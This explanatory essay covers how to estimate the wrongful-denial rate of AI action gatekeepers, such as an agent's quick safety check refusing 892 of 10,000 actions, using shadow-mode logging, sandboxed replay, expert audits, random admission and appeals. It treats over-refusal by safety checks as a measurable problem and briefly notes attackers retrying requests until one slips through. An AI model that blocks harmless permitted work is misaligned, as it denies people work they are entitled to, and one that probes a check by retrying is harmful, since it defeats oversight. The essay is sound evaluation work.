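Statisticians call it the selective labels problem when outcomes are known only for approved cases. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that nobody can calculate a decision rule's average error from those cases alone without further assumptions. Suppose the quick check refuses 892 of 10,000 actions. The company can see what the other 9,108 did, but the refused ones could all have been dangerous or all harmless, so wrongful denials could be anywhere from zero to about 9% of all actions.

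A gatekeeper that learns only from its approvals may never correct itself. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a gatekeeper accepts only one kind of applicant and sees only successes among them. Each update on those results gives it more reason to keep accepting that kind, and it learns nothing about the others.

One statistical remedy, called reject inference, predicts the outcomes of refused cases from similar approved cases. This works if the two groups are alike. But if a reviewer refused a request because of something the data doesn't record, the prediction will be wrong. The same problem affects the evaluation of new reviewers because the available data comes from decisions made under the old system, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out.

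### Ways to count them

The simplest remedy is to log refusals without enforcing them, as NIST recommends before a company turns on an allowlist. Pal and colleagues describe running their guardrail in this "shadow mode" on real traffic so they could add legitimate requests missing from the list of permitted purposes. A company can also test a strict rule while enforcing a more lenient one. Auto mode suits this because its slower check releases most of the harmless actions that its quick check flags. Anthropic could follow those actions to see what would have been lost if the quick check alone had decided.

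Logging a rule's decisions without enforcing them provides no information about actions that the current rule already blocks. It also can't show how attackers would adapt, because they have no reason to adapt to a rule that nobody enforces. Somebody still has to judge which of the logged decisions were mistakes.

A company can sometimes find out what a refused action would have done. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* tracked the market after an automated cryptocurrency trader turned down a trade. A company can similarly run an agent's refused commands in a sealed workspace like Caper's, though this doesn't work for emails or payments.

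Blind expert audits, like the one that would measure Apple's wrongful-denial rate, can cover almost any kind of refusal. If 95% of refused requests were harmless, a random sample of 400 would show this to within about two percentage points. But the experts are still predicting what would have happened, and they may make the same mistakes as the original reviewer.

Random admission shows what refused actions would actually do, but it is suitable only when the stakes are low, and never when a single mistake could do serious permanent damage. Suppose the company allows a random 5% of the 892 refused actions, so that each one admitted represents 20 refused. About 45 would go through, of which about two would be dangerous if the base rate is 0.5%. At $50 of damage each, the experiment would cost about $100. The company should exclude repeated requests, or an attacker could keep trying until one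 got in by chance.

Appeals cost less to collect, but they give only a minimum count of wrongful denials. If users appealed 60 of the 892 refusals and won 45 times, the company would have found only 45 of about 846 wrongful denials. Most people don't appeal over a small delay, and some never hear about the block. Appeals are more useful for spotting changes, because a sudden rise in successful appeals after a new rule suggests that the rule is blocking harmless work.
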